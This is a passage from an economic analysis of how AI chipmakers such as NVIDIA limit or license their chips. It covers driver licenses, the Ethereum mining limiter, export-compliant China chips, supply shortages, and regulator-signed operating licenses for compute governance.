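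Expiring licenses could also let a chipmaker collect some of the rent that cloud companies now earn on its chips. A chipmaker that sells to cloud companies outright still has Coase's problem, because those companies have to guess how soon a better chip will make the ones they are buying less valuable. With expiring licenses, the chipmaker could share that risk. But it would have to persuade the cloud companies, which are large buyers, to give a supplier the power to raise their costs at every renewal.

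## Do AI chipmakers gain from limiting their own chips?

NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI accelerators, gains from limiting its gaming cards because some customers would otherwise buy them instead of accelerators. It has much less reason to limit the accelerators, at least in late 2026, because it can sell all it makes at full price. It has also weakened chips for China, but American export rules determined what it had to cut.

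### Keeping gaming cards out of data centers

NVIDIA used to separate gamers from other customers by slowing 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and games don't. In 2013, for example, its GeForce GTX 780 Ti for gamers and its Tesla K40 for data centers used the same die, but the gaming card did 64-bit calculations at 1/24 of its 32-bit speed and the Tesla did them at 1/3. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, the limit had no effect on games but badly slowed common data-center work. Then AI became a large part of that work. AI software doesn't need 64-bit arithmetic, so customers began filling data centers with gaming cards.

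NVIDIA responded around the start of 2018 by changing the license for its GeForce drivers, the software a computer needs to use the cards. The new license prohibited "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing. The Register (2018) noted that organizations would now have to buy more expensive products such as the Tesla V100. According to Data Center Dynamics, NVIDIA said it had not built the gaming cards for data centers, though many people thought it wanted customers to buy the similar but more expensive Tesla line. NVIDIA's explanation has some technical merit, because a card made for a PC may overheat in a packed server. But NVIDIA still allowed cryptocurrency mining, which also runs cards hard around the clock.

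The restriction applies to the driver because, under NVIDIA's license, the hardware "is sold" while the software is "only licensed for use". Since the Lexmark ruling, NVIDIA can't use patents to restrict how a card is used after selling it, but it still holds the copyright in the driver. A customer who breaks the terms automatically loses the license and must destroy its copies of the software.

NVIDIA can enforce its GeForce license only when it learns of a violation, and it may not always want to act. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone starting a cloud company pointed out that other companies openly rented out GeForce cards for machine learning, and that one of them claimed to belong to NVIDIA's program for start-ups. The reply confirmed that such use broke the license.

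A lock on the chip could do this job better. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms, which can be cheaper than buying data-center chips or can avoid export controls. The paper suggests that chipmakers may therefore gain from monitoring how customers use chips, and it describes encrypted links that could limit how many accelerators a customer can connect. A limit like that on gaming cards would come close to McAfee's ideal restriction, because a gamer needs only one card. The paper doesn't estimate how much a vendor would earn from it.

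NVIDIA already limits some of its chips in hardware. Its recent gaming cards have no connector for NVLink, its fast link between chips. Each of their processor blocks also does the 16-bit matrix arithmetic common in AI training at half the rate of a block in professional cards with the same die. The limit has moved from arithmetic on long numbers to arithmetic on shorter ones, as one would expect once AI companies became the customers willing to pay most. But NVIDIA's largest accelerators have their own dies, and they differ from gaming cards mostly because they are designed differently, not because the gaming cards have capacity switched off.

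For NVIDIA, protecting accelerator sales is worth some lost gaming revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it took in $107.6 billion from data centers and $8.2 billion from everything else, including gaming.

### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that the drivers for its new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Miners earned coins by having computers repeat a calculation that graphics cards do well, and they were buying cards that gamers wanted. NVIDIA said the limit was meant to get the cards to gamers. It did not apply the limit to cards it had already sold (PC Gamer, *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*).

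At the same time, NVIDIA introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate line of cards for miners with no display outputs. This was a form of binning. NVIDIA said the cards used chips that did not meet the requirements for a gaming card, so selling them would not leave gamers with fewer cards.

The two products fit the theory of damaged goods well. A gamer lost nothing from the limiter, while a miner lost about half the card's Ethereum income and might have bought a CMP instead. The CMP also addressed the problem of used cards competing with NVIDIA's new ones, which NVIDIA didn't mention in its announcement. When mining stops paying, miners sell their cards to gamers, but a CMP is of little use to a gamer because it can't drive a monitor.

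The CMP was not obviously a better product for miners, although NVIDIA claimed it was optimized for mining. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the fastest model, the 90HX, with an unlimited RTX 3080. The 90HX was 12 percent slower and used 43 percent more power. The RTX 3080 figures came from a website for miners, who tune their cards, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the 90HX. AnandTech thought the 90HX made sense only if it was really cheap, at around $600. NVIDIA sold $550 million of CMPs in its fiscal year 2022, but only $24 million of that in the last quarter.

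TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an NVIDIA spokesman as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented the limiter's removal. The limiter lasted about three weeks, until NVIDIA released a driver for developers in mid-March that accidentally removed it in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored it, but by May HEXUS was reporting that the original measures had been easy to evade.

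NVIDIA then made the limit harder to avoid and extended it to more cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have it too. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* dates the first of these cards to late May and a revised RTX 3060 to mid-May. NVIDIA labeled the new cards "Lite Hash Rate", so miners could at least tell which cards were limited.

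This version lasted longer. Within months, mining software had recovered part of the lost speed. In 2022, hackers who had stolen data from NVIDIA demanded that it remove the limiter, and then in May the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored nearly all of the lost speed on most limited cards. In September, Ethereum switched to a system that involves no mining, which removed the reason for the limit. Users found that a driver released the next month no longer applied it.

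The limiter probably did little for gamers even while it worked. Broekhuijsen's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7 a Day* found that a limited card could still earn up to $7 a day from mining. If that rate had lasted, a card bought at the list price of $329 would have paid for itself in under seven weeks. Broekhuijsen also noted that this generation of cards had been selling out before the latest surge in mining, because NVIDIA could not make enough of them.

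NVIDIA's limiter on Ethereum mining interests people who want governments to regulate AI through hardware, because vendors rarely restrict a type of use. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, cites it in a call for research proposals as an example of a chip rule enforced by standard security features. The limiter shows that a vendor can recognize one kind of computation and slow it down. But Ethereum's calculation was fixed and publicly known, which made it easier to recognize than most AI work, and people who wanted mining income still defeated the limit. NVIDIA could tolerate this because it had sold the cards at full price.

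### Chips made to fit export rules

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA responded by making weaker versions of its chips that it could still sell there. These were damaged goods, but NVIDIA chose what to disable based on the export rules.

| China version | Original | What NVIDIA reduced | What it kept or increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 GB per second | Arithmetic speed, memory |
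| H800 (2023) | H100 | Link speed, from 900 to 400 GB per second; 64-bit arithmetic, from 34 to 1 trillion operations per second | 16-bit arithmetic, memory |
| H20 (2024) | H100 | 16-bit arithmetic, from 989 to 148 trillion operations per second | Link speed stayed at 900 GB per second; memory rose from 80 to 96 GB |

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with links of at least 600 GB per second, so a chip with slower links escaped it. In October 2023 the government dropped link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It now scored chips by multiplying their operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and also considered performance relative to die size. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, just under the nearest threshold of 2,400. NVIDIA also kept a gaming card,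 the RTX 5090 D, just under a limit, with a score of 4,750 against 4,800. The card has as many working processor blocks as the ordinary RTX 5090.

A vendor that sets its own limits wants the cheap version to be unattractive to customers who can afford the full one, which is why Dupuit's railway left the roof off its third-class carriages. NVIDIA had no such reason to make its China chips worse. American laboratories could buy the H100 and Chinese ones legally could not, so NVIDIA didn't need to steer anyone away from the weaker chip. It reduced what the rule measured and kept the rest as good as it could, even giving the H20 more memory than the H100. Memory helps a chip run large models for users, so the H20 was more useful for that work than its score suggests.

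Customers can also adapt to a limit over time. Slow links between chips should make it harder to train large models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by designing its software around the chips' slow links. A vendor that uses slow links to separate laboratories from small customers might therefore find them less effective each year.

It is unclear how much of the H20's missing performance was dormant capacity. The chip reportedly uses 78 of the 144 processor blocks on its die, while the H100 uses 132. Some H20s may therefore have contained dies with too many faults for an H100, especially since demand for H100s gave NVIDIA a strong reason to use good dies for those. But the reduction was far larger than faults alone would require.

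Selling a chip designed for one country's rules is risky because the rules can change after the chip is made. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. By then NVIDIA had written off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could not easily sell elsewhere. Sales to some buyers outside China added $180 million to its results the next quarter, Fortune (2025) reports. Once exports were allowed again, NVIDIA thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in a quarter. It sold about $50 million worth that quarter because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call.

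A key that restored the missing performance would have made the leftover H20s easier to sell. But an export regulator would be unlikely to accept a limit that the vendor, or anyone who stole its keys, could reverse once the chip was in China.

The next chip that NVIDIA got permission to sell to China was the H200, an improved H100. It is a full chip from an older generation, not a damaged good, and the American government agreed to its sale in December 2025, once NVIDIA had something better to sell at home. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were this low even though Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, as The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia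 H200 Exports to China* reported.

China has been the more reluctant side. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American licenses are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside mainland China. NVIDIA forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027, assuming no revenue from data-center processors in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

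### When every chip already has a buyer

In the market with 60 high buyers and 40 low ones, selling a reduced version stopped adding to profit once each chip cost more than $15, and a shortage raises that cost by whatever the chip would have earned elsewhere. The shortage of AI accelerators is severe. An accelerator needs wafers, memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one unit. If any of these runs short, selling a chip with part of it switched off uses supplies that could have gone into a chip sold at full price.

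NVIDIA said on its August 2026 earnings call that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its next fiscal year, in January 2028 (StatementDog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Customers' forecasts implied that sales would double in that year, but NVIDIA expected growth of only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supplies. It singled out memory, whose price had risen more than it expected and was still rising.

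*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that NVIDIA raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent in November. NVIDIA's results so far and its forecast for the current quarter total about $424 billion for this fiscal year. If customers still want twice that next year and NVIDIA delivers 75 percent more, about $106 billion of demand will go unmet. Customers may be exaggerating their needs to secure a place in the queue, but the gap is too large for exaggeration alone to explain. NVIDIA also has an interest in overstating demand, but it is committing its own money to supply, with commitments that rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

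The earlier example of small firms and laboratories shows how such a shortage affects versioning. Suppose there are 100 of each, and each wants one chip. A chip still costs $4,000 to make. Laboratories will pay $30,000 for the full version, but only $28,000 if the vendor also sells small firms a version with a slow interconnect for $10,000.

| Chips the vendor can make | Profit from full version only, at $30,000 | Profit from both versions |
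|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2.60 million (100 sold) | $3.00 million (100 full, 100 slow) |
| 120 | $2.60 million (100 sold) | $2.52 million (100 full, 20 slow) |
| 80 | $2.08 million (80 sold) | $1.56 million (60 full, 20 slow) |

With 200 chips, the slow version adds $400,000. With 120, the vendor has 20 left over after supplying the laboratories. It earns $6,000 on each of these, or $120,000, but loses $200,000 by discounting the other 100 by $2,000 each. It needs at least 34 leftover chips to come out ahead. With 80 chips, it has none left over, and each slow chip takes the place of one that a laboratory would have bought.

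NVIDIA's sales of the H200 in China are a milder example of this. They made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $890 million, and earned a lower margin than the rest of its business. These sales don't force NVIDIA to give American customers a discount, so they are worthwhile if they bring in more than the same supplies would earn in another product. That is hard to achieve while customers are waiting for newer chips that sell for more.

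Whether chipmakers gain from limiting their own chips depends largely on which input is scarce. Suppose memory is the bottleneck. A large accelerator that uses eight stacks of memory and earns $24,000 above its other costs makes $3,000 per stack. A smaller chip that uses two stacks and earns $8,000 on the same basis makes $4,000 per stack, so the vendor should make more of the smaller chip, even though each one earns less. A large chip with half its processor blocks switched off would still need all eight stacks. A memory shortage therefore favors designing or assembling a smaller product over disabling part of a larger one.

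Faulty chips are also an exception. A die with a broken block can't become a full-price accelerator, so selling it as a lesser version doesn't displace a full-price sale if there is spare memory and packaging. In a shortage, a vendor has even more reason to use every such die and less reason to switch off parts that work.

Customers who are short of electricity and buildings are also less interested in weaker chips. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said on the August call that securing land, power and a building can take two or three years. A company that has waited that long for a grid connection wants as much computing as it can get from each megawatt. A chip with disabled blocks might be cheap to buy but still take up space that a better chip could use.

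A shortage removes a vendor's reason to sell a limited version at a discount, but the vendor may still care who gets the chips. NVIDIA introduced its mining limiter during a shortage, and the limited RTX 3060 was not a cheaper version of an unlimited card. Every card would have sold at the same price whoever bought it, so NVIDIA gave up no revenue by steering cards toward gamers, whom it expected to still be customers when mining stopped.

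The shortage also reduces what NVIDIA could earn from the kind of lock O'Gara and colleagues describe. If a company builds a data center from gaming cards instead of accelerators, another customer will buy the accelerators, so NVIDIA loses a sale only when it has some left over.

### Large buyers

Offering several versions of a product helps a seller that can't tell its customers apart, but NVIDIA knows its largest customers well. In the quarter to October 2026, the hyperscalers, a handful of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run the biggest clouds, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, of its data-center revenue. A company that negotiates orders of this size can set prices and terms for each customer without disabling any circuitry, which is closer to first-degree price discrimination than to versioning.

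These buyers can also bargain. NVIDIA said in August that it had given some customers with strong credit more time to pay for large orders, and its average wait for payment had risen to 60 days. Amazon had just agreed to install another two million NVIDIA chips by mid-2028. A buyer of that size would notice if part of each chip were switched off, and could make turning it on a condition of the order.

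A large customer could design its own chip. Designing a large 2-nanometre chip costs an estimated $725 million, which is $72,500 per chip for a customer that needs 10,000 chips but about $363 per chip for one that needs two million. If a vendor charged $1,000 per chip to unlock a feature, the larger customer would pay $2 billion, more than enough to develop an alternative. Amazon and Google already have their own AI chips, and some AI laboratories are developing theirs.

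Huang argued on the August call that custom chips don't threaten NVIDIA much, because its platform can train and run any model in any cloud. He has an interest in saying so, but customers do keep buying. Customers who design their own chips also still face the shortage, because those chips need a factory, packaging and memory too. The threat of custom chips therefore probably restrains NVIDIA less now than it would if supply were plentiful, but it still gives large customers a reason to refuse a lock that would make them more dependent on the vendor.

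NVIDIA can also help customers who can't pay full price at once to buy the full chip, instead of taking the textbook approach of selling them a weaker one at a discount. AI laboratories want more chips than they can finance, so NVIDIA has invested nearly $50 billion in them and guaranteed some of their commitments. This keeps the chip's price up but exposes NVIDIA to losses if the laboratories fail.

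NVIDIA has begun offering smaller cloud companies a contract that resembles metering. NVIDIA guarantees a minimum income on part of a data center's capacity, which helps the owner borrow, and takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, said the company is "paid twice", once for the hardware and again as customers use it. NVIDIA therefore earns some of the money that an expiring license would bring in, without putting a lock on the chip.

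### When limiting accelerators would pay again

NVIDIA would have more reason to sell limited accelerators if it had chips left over after serving everyone willing to pay full price. In the example above, that required 34 spare chips for every 100 laboratories. NVIDIA could have spare chips if factories catch up with demand, which it doesn't expect before 2028, or if demand falls, which could happen much faster. NVIDIA's supply agreements run through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala, so if demand fell, it might have to choose between cutting all its prices and selling a limited version to customers who would not otherwise buy.

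A chipmaker would also gain more from limiting its chips if it had more small customers. NVIDIA's data-center sales to buyers other than hyperscalers, including smaller clouds, industrial companies and governments, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion. Many of these buyers don't want to design chips, and NVIDIA knows less about what each would pay. If most of them ran modest models on a few chips, NVIDIA could separate them from the laboratories by selling a version with a slow interconnect. But some smaller clouds rent their chips to laboratories and hyperscalers, so a buyer's size doesn't always show how much the final user would pay.

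The end of the shortage would also weaken NVIDIA's market power, because AMD, Google and others would have the supplies to make more chips. Selling a damaged good depends on that power. Kerravala argues that NVIDIA's real advantage lies in its software, systems and supply chain. If so, NVIDIA might keep enough power over prices to sell limited versions of its chips even when other companies can make comparable ones.

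Plentiful supply would also revive the problem of selling durable goods. Buyers have little reason to wait for lower prices while chips are scarce and getting more expensive, but they could wait if NVIDIA had unsold stock. Older accelerators, which now run at full capacity, would start to compete with new ones. NVIDIA might then want licenses that expire, but it would have to persuade customers, who would have more suppliers to choose from, to accept them.

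## How does a governance license differ from a commercial one?

A vendor will normally issue a commercial license once the customer pays, but a regulator can withhold a governance license regardless of payment. The chipmaker may therefore lose a customer who would pay full price. A chip could check either kind of license in almost the same way.

### From signed file to halted chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately simple version of offline licensing. The design builds on the CNAS proposal and a similar one from RAND, but a firmware update could add it to existing chips, including some that customers already own. NVIDIA's public documentation suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features.

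Each license is a small file containing the identification number of one chip, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key and follows these steps:

1. When the chip starts up, or has used up its last license, it looks in its memory for a new one.
2. It checks that the file names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature is the regulator's.
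3. If the file passes, the chip records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. If no file passes, it reports that it needs a license and refuses to compute.
4. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles a second, for example, it would last just under six days. The owner could load several licenses in advance, but in this design they would lose the rest of the current one if they switched the chip off.

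The length of a license determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If the regulator stops renewing six-day licenses, a chip runs for another three days on average, and with sixty-day licenses it runs for another month. Very short licenses may be impractical because the safest place to record used licenses is in the chip's fuses, which Petrie thinks may have room for only tens or hundreds of records. A chip with room for 100 records that has to last four years would need licenses of about 15 days each.

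Counting cycles measures roughly how long a chip has run, not what it was doing. Petrie therefore expects the firmware to be simpler than NVIDIA's mining limiter, which had to recognize a particular kind of work, and estimates that a robust version would take about six months to develop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead suggests requiring a license only for certain actions, such as very large training runs, and describes a license for any use as "effectively a remote off-switch". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions slowing a chip down instead of stopping it when its license expires.

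### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no American law requires operating licenses, and none did when Petrie wrote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says manufacturers would probably include the mechanism only if a regulation or treaty required it.

Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, proposed something close to a governance license. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he planned a bill that would require exported AI chips to verify their location and would stop them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The startup restriction would have tied an export license to a key on the chip.

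The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, deals mainly with location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could comply through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for a way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, which would not require the chip to stop working.

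The same text requires the Commerce Department to assess "enhanced" mechanisms within two years and lets it mandate them up to two years after that. An operating license might qualify, but the department would not have to choose one and could take until about the end of 2030 to mandate anything.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law.

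Existing export controls might offer another route. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) does not count security requirements attached to export licenses for advanced AI chips as a new mandate on business, because exporters already need those licenses from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This budget classification doesn't determine what BIS may lawfully require, but it is consistent with CNAS's suggestion of linking an operating license to the terms of an export license. That link would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

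### The two licenses compared

| | Commercial license | Governance license |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The vendor | A regulator, or several |
| What the buyer must do | Pay and load the file | Show that it may use the chip, load the file and keep reapplying |
| What ends a refusal | Payment | A change in the regulator's judgment |
| What refusal costs the vendor | Usually nothing, because the customer wasn't paying | The profit on a sale, or on later orders |
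| What counts as success | Revenue | Less harm, with little disruption to other users |

Under a governance license, a buyer still has work to do after first winning approval. In Petrie's design, the owner would send the regulator its chips' identification numbers, possibly with details of their location and purpose. Owners could automate most of this reporting, and most AI chips belong to large companies that can handle it. Smaller firms already find export licensing slow. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, as saying that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

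A late governance license would also do more damage than a late commercial key. Customers without an Intel On Demand key lost the use of an accelerator, but the rest of the processor still worked. In Petrie's design, a chip without a license does nothing. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, or about $20 a day. If a regulator renews the licenses for 100,000 chips a day late, the owners lose about $2 million. The regulator also lacks a vendor's financial incentive to be prompt, since a vendor risks losing revenue when it is slow to issue a paid key.

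### What a refusal costs

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. Each time a regulator blocks a sale, the vendor loses $20,000 in profit. The benefit goes to the people the chip would have harmed, most of whom have no dealings with the vendor.

Let m be the vendor's margin on a chip, h the expected harm from selling it, and s the share of that harm that the vendor would bear itself, through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Left to decide alone, the vendor refuses a buyer only if

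s × h > m.

A regulator that counts everyone's gains and losses refuses if

h > m + b,

where b is what the buyer gains from the purchase. The vendor leaves out the buyer's gain and most of the harm, but the harm can be far larger.

Suppose a buyer wants 1,000 chips and values each at $35,000. Refusing the sale would cost the vendor $20 million and the buyer $5 million, but the buyer might use the chips to cause $5 billion of harm. The regulator should refuse if the chance of that is above 0.5 percent. A vendor that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would refuse only above 4 percent, and a vendor that expected to bear none would never refuse. At 2 percent, the expected harm is $100 million, four times the combined cost of refusal to the vendor and buyer, but either vendor would still make the sale.

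A real regulator may instead be too strict. Officials are likely to get more blame for a disaster involving a chip they approved than for useful work that a refusal prevented. If they ignore m and b, they will turn away buyers who pose very little risk.

The vendor's loss also depends on when the refusal comes and how scarce chips are. The vendor loses the full $20,000 only when it has chips to spare, because in a shortage the next buyer will pay the same price.

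By the time a regulator refuses to renew a license, the vendor has already been paid for the chip. But it may still lose that customer's later orders, and other buyers will pay less if they fear the same treatment. A buyer who sees a 1 percent chance of losing a $30,000 chip halfway through its life would pay about $150 less for it. On a million chips, the vendor would lose $150 million, even if the regulator never refused a renewal. Clear rules would reduce this loss, because buyers who expected to comply would have less to fear.

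### How much enforcement each side wants

A vendor keeps spending on enforcement until the next dollar recovers less than a dollar of revenue, while a regulator weighs that dollar against the harm it prevents. If another $1 million would stop n chips from running without a license, the vendor spends it when r × n is more than $1 million, where r is the average revenue recovered per chip stopped. The regulator uses the same test but replaces r with h, the average harm prevented per chip stopped, measured in dollars.

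In the table's example, each additional $1 million stops half as many chips as the one before. For unpaid use, 30 percent of the users stopped then buy a $20,000 license, so r is $6,000. For smuggled chips bought at full price, every chip stopped means one fewer sale, so r is −$20,000. Expected harm is $30,000 per chip in both cases.

| Spending on enforcement | Chips stopped | Vendor's gain, unpaid use | Vendor's gain, smuggled chips | Harm prevented |
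|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st million | 400 | $2.4 million | −$8 million | $12 million |
| 2nd million | 200 | $1.2 million | −$4 million | $6 million |
| 3rd million | 100 | $0.6 million | −$2 million | $3 million |
| 4th million | 50 | $0.3 million | −$1 million | $1.5 million |
| 5th million | 25 | $0.15 million | −$0.5 million | $0.75 million |

The regulator would spend $4 million on enforcement whether the violation was unpaid use or smuggling. The vendor would spend $2 million to prevent unpaid use but nothing to prevent smuggling, because stopping smuggling would lose it money even if enforcement were free.

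A regulator sometimes wants less enforcement than a vendor. If the people using chips without paying are mostly harmless, and the expected harm is only $4,000 per chip, the regulator would stop after spending the first million dollars on enforcement, while the vendor would spend a second million.

Commercial and governance licenses also differ in which violations matter. Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 chips run without a valid license. A vendor loses at most 2 percent of its license revenue, wherever the chips are. A regulator has little to worry about if 2,000 people have one chip each, but if one organization has all 2,000, it has nearly as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. A lock that works 98 percent of the time could therefore be good enough for a vendor but not for a regulator.

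### Where the interests coincide

Theft is the easiest case. Petrie points out that a stolen chip would stop working once its license ran out, which makes it less worth stealing. The vendor benefits less directly than the customer, because a customer whose chips are stolen has already paid for them and may buy replacements. But customers should pay more for a chip that thieves don't want. If a $30,000 chip has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, preventing the theft is worth up to $300 to its owner.

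The vendor and the regulator would both like to detect unpaid use, the vendor to collect payment and the regulator to learn who the user is. They want different outcomes if the user offers to pay but is someone the regulator would refuse.

A vendor and a regulator can use the same location lock to stop different kinds of resale between countries. Suppose a vendor charges $30,000 for a chip in one country and $24,000 in a poorer one. The vendor loses $6,000 whenever a trader buys a chip in the poorer country and resells it in the richer one, so it would like chips to work only where it sold them. The regulator may not mind this resale if both countries are allowed to have the chips. Now suppose a trader buys a chip for $30,000 and smuggles it into a country where the vendor may not sell it. The regulator wants that chip to stop working, but the vendor has received its full price and had no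 legal sale there to lose.

Smuggling of this kind is common. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of NVIDIA's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. Smugglers keep any markup, but someone has to buy the chips before they can be smuggled.

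NVIDIA's recent behavior seems to contradict the idea that a vendor won't police paying customers. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that NVIDIA also now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating chips to them.

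The timing suggests that political pressure changed NVIDIA's position. The company introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and a May 2026 blog post promoted it as a way for customers to view their chips, monitor their health and check their integrity. NVIDIA made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds only when Congress was investigating its compliance with export controls, days before its chief executive testified. Foster says that when he discussed the location requirements privately with NVIDIA's staff, they told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," while NVIDIA's industry association was calling the requirements potentially infeasible. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this, but its software makes the account plausible.

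The shortage also means that policing costs NVIDIA little. Smuggled chips worth $1 billion equal about 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. NVIDIA also has a commercial use for customer lists. It can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule, so it evidently wants to know that chips will go straight into use.

Even under pressure, NVIDIA set a looser rule for large data centers than BIS did. In early November, NVIDIA told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). A data center with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Two weeks later, BIS closed the gap in the rules that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad freely. Overseas data centers now need an American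 license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If BIS counts points as it does when scoring chips for export, that limit equals about 760 H100s. NVIDIA said it would apply the new rule worldwide and asked Congress to write it into law.

### Who holds the key

CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licenses. The choice matters because whoever signs the licenses can keep a chip running, or stop it by declining to sign. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". In its model, the key holder sets the limit on computing through a slow online process, and the chip enforces that limit quickly offline.

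Petrie doesn't say which organization should decide, but argues that it should probably not be the chipmaker, which has a conflict of interest because, for example, denying licenses could bring it bad publicity. Lost sales are an even clearer conflict when chips are plentiful. O'Gara and colleagues prefer public oversight because they think government bodies are more likely to pursue safety without commercial incentives getting in the way.

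A chipmaker could still deliver the licenses. Under Petrie's proposal, the owner applies to the regulator, the regulator signs a license for each chip it approves, and the chipmaker distributes the files from its existing servers, so the regulator doesn't have to build and run its own delivery service. The chipmaker can't approve a chip itself, whether by accident or to please a customer, because it doesn't have the regulator's secret key and any change to the file would invalidate the signature.

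The vendor could, however, withhold a license file that the regulator had approved, for example in a dispute over an unpaid bill. Letting owners collect the same file directly from the regulator would prevent this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the file could arrive on a physical drive.

The chipmaker keeps some control even when a regulator holds the signing key. It writes and signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it determines whose licenses the chip accepts. Petrie recommends that independent auditors review the design, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping it cheap and not disturbing customers.

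A single regulator might also abuse the key or refuse licenses for political reasons, which would worry foreign buyers in particular. Several regulators could share the power instead. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from all of them or from a fraction such as two-thirds, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also considers approval by several independent parties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions the opposite arrangement, in which a license from any one of several governments is enough.

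The number of governments that must sign strongly affects how many applications fail. If three governments each independently refuse 10 percent of applications, 27.1 percent fail when all three must sign, 2.8 percent when two must, and 0.1 percent when any one is enough. Accepting any one signature gives buyers the most protection from a hostile government, but it lets the most lenient government decide for everyone. A vendor that wanted to lose as few customers as possible would favor the one-signature rule.

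## Could commercial interest pay for governance licensing?

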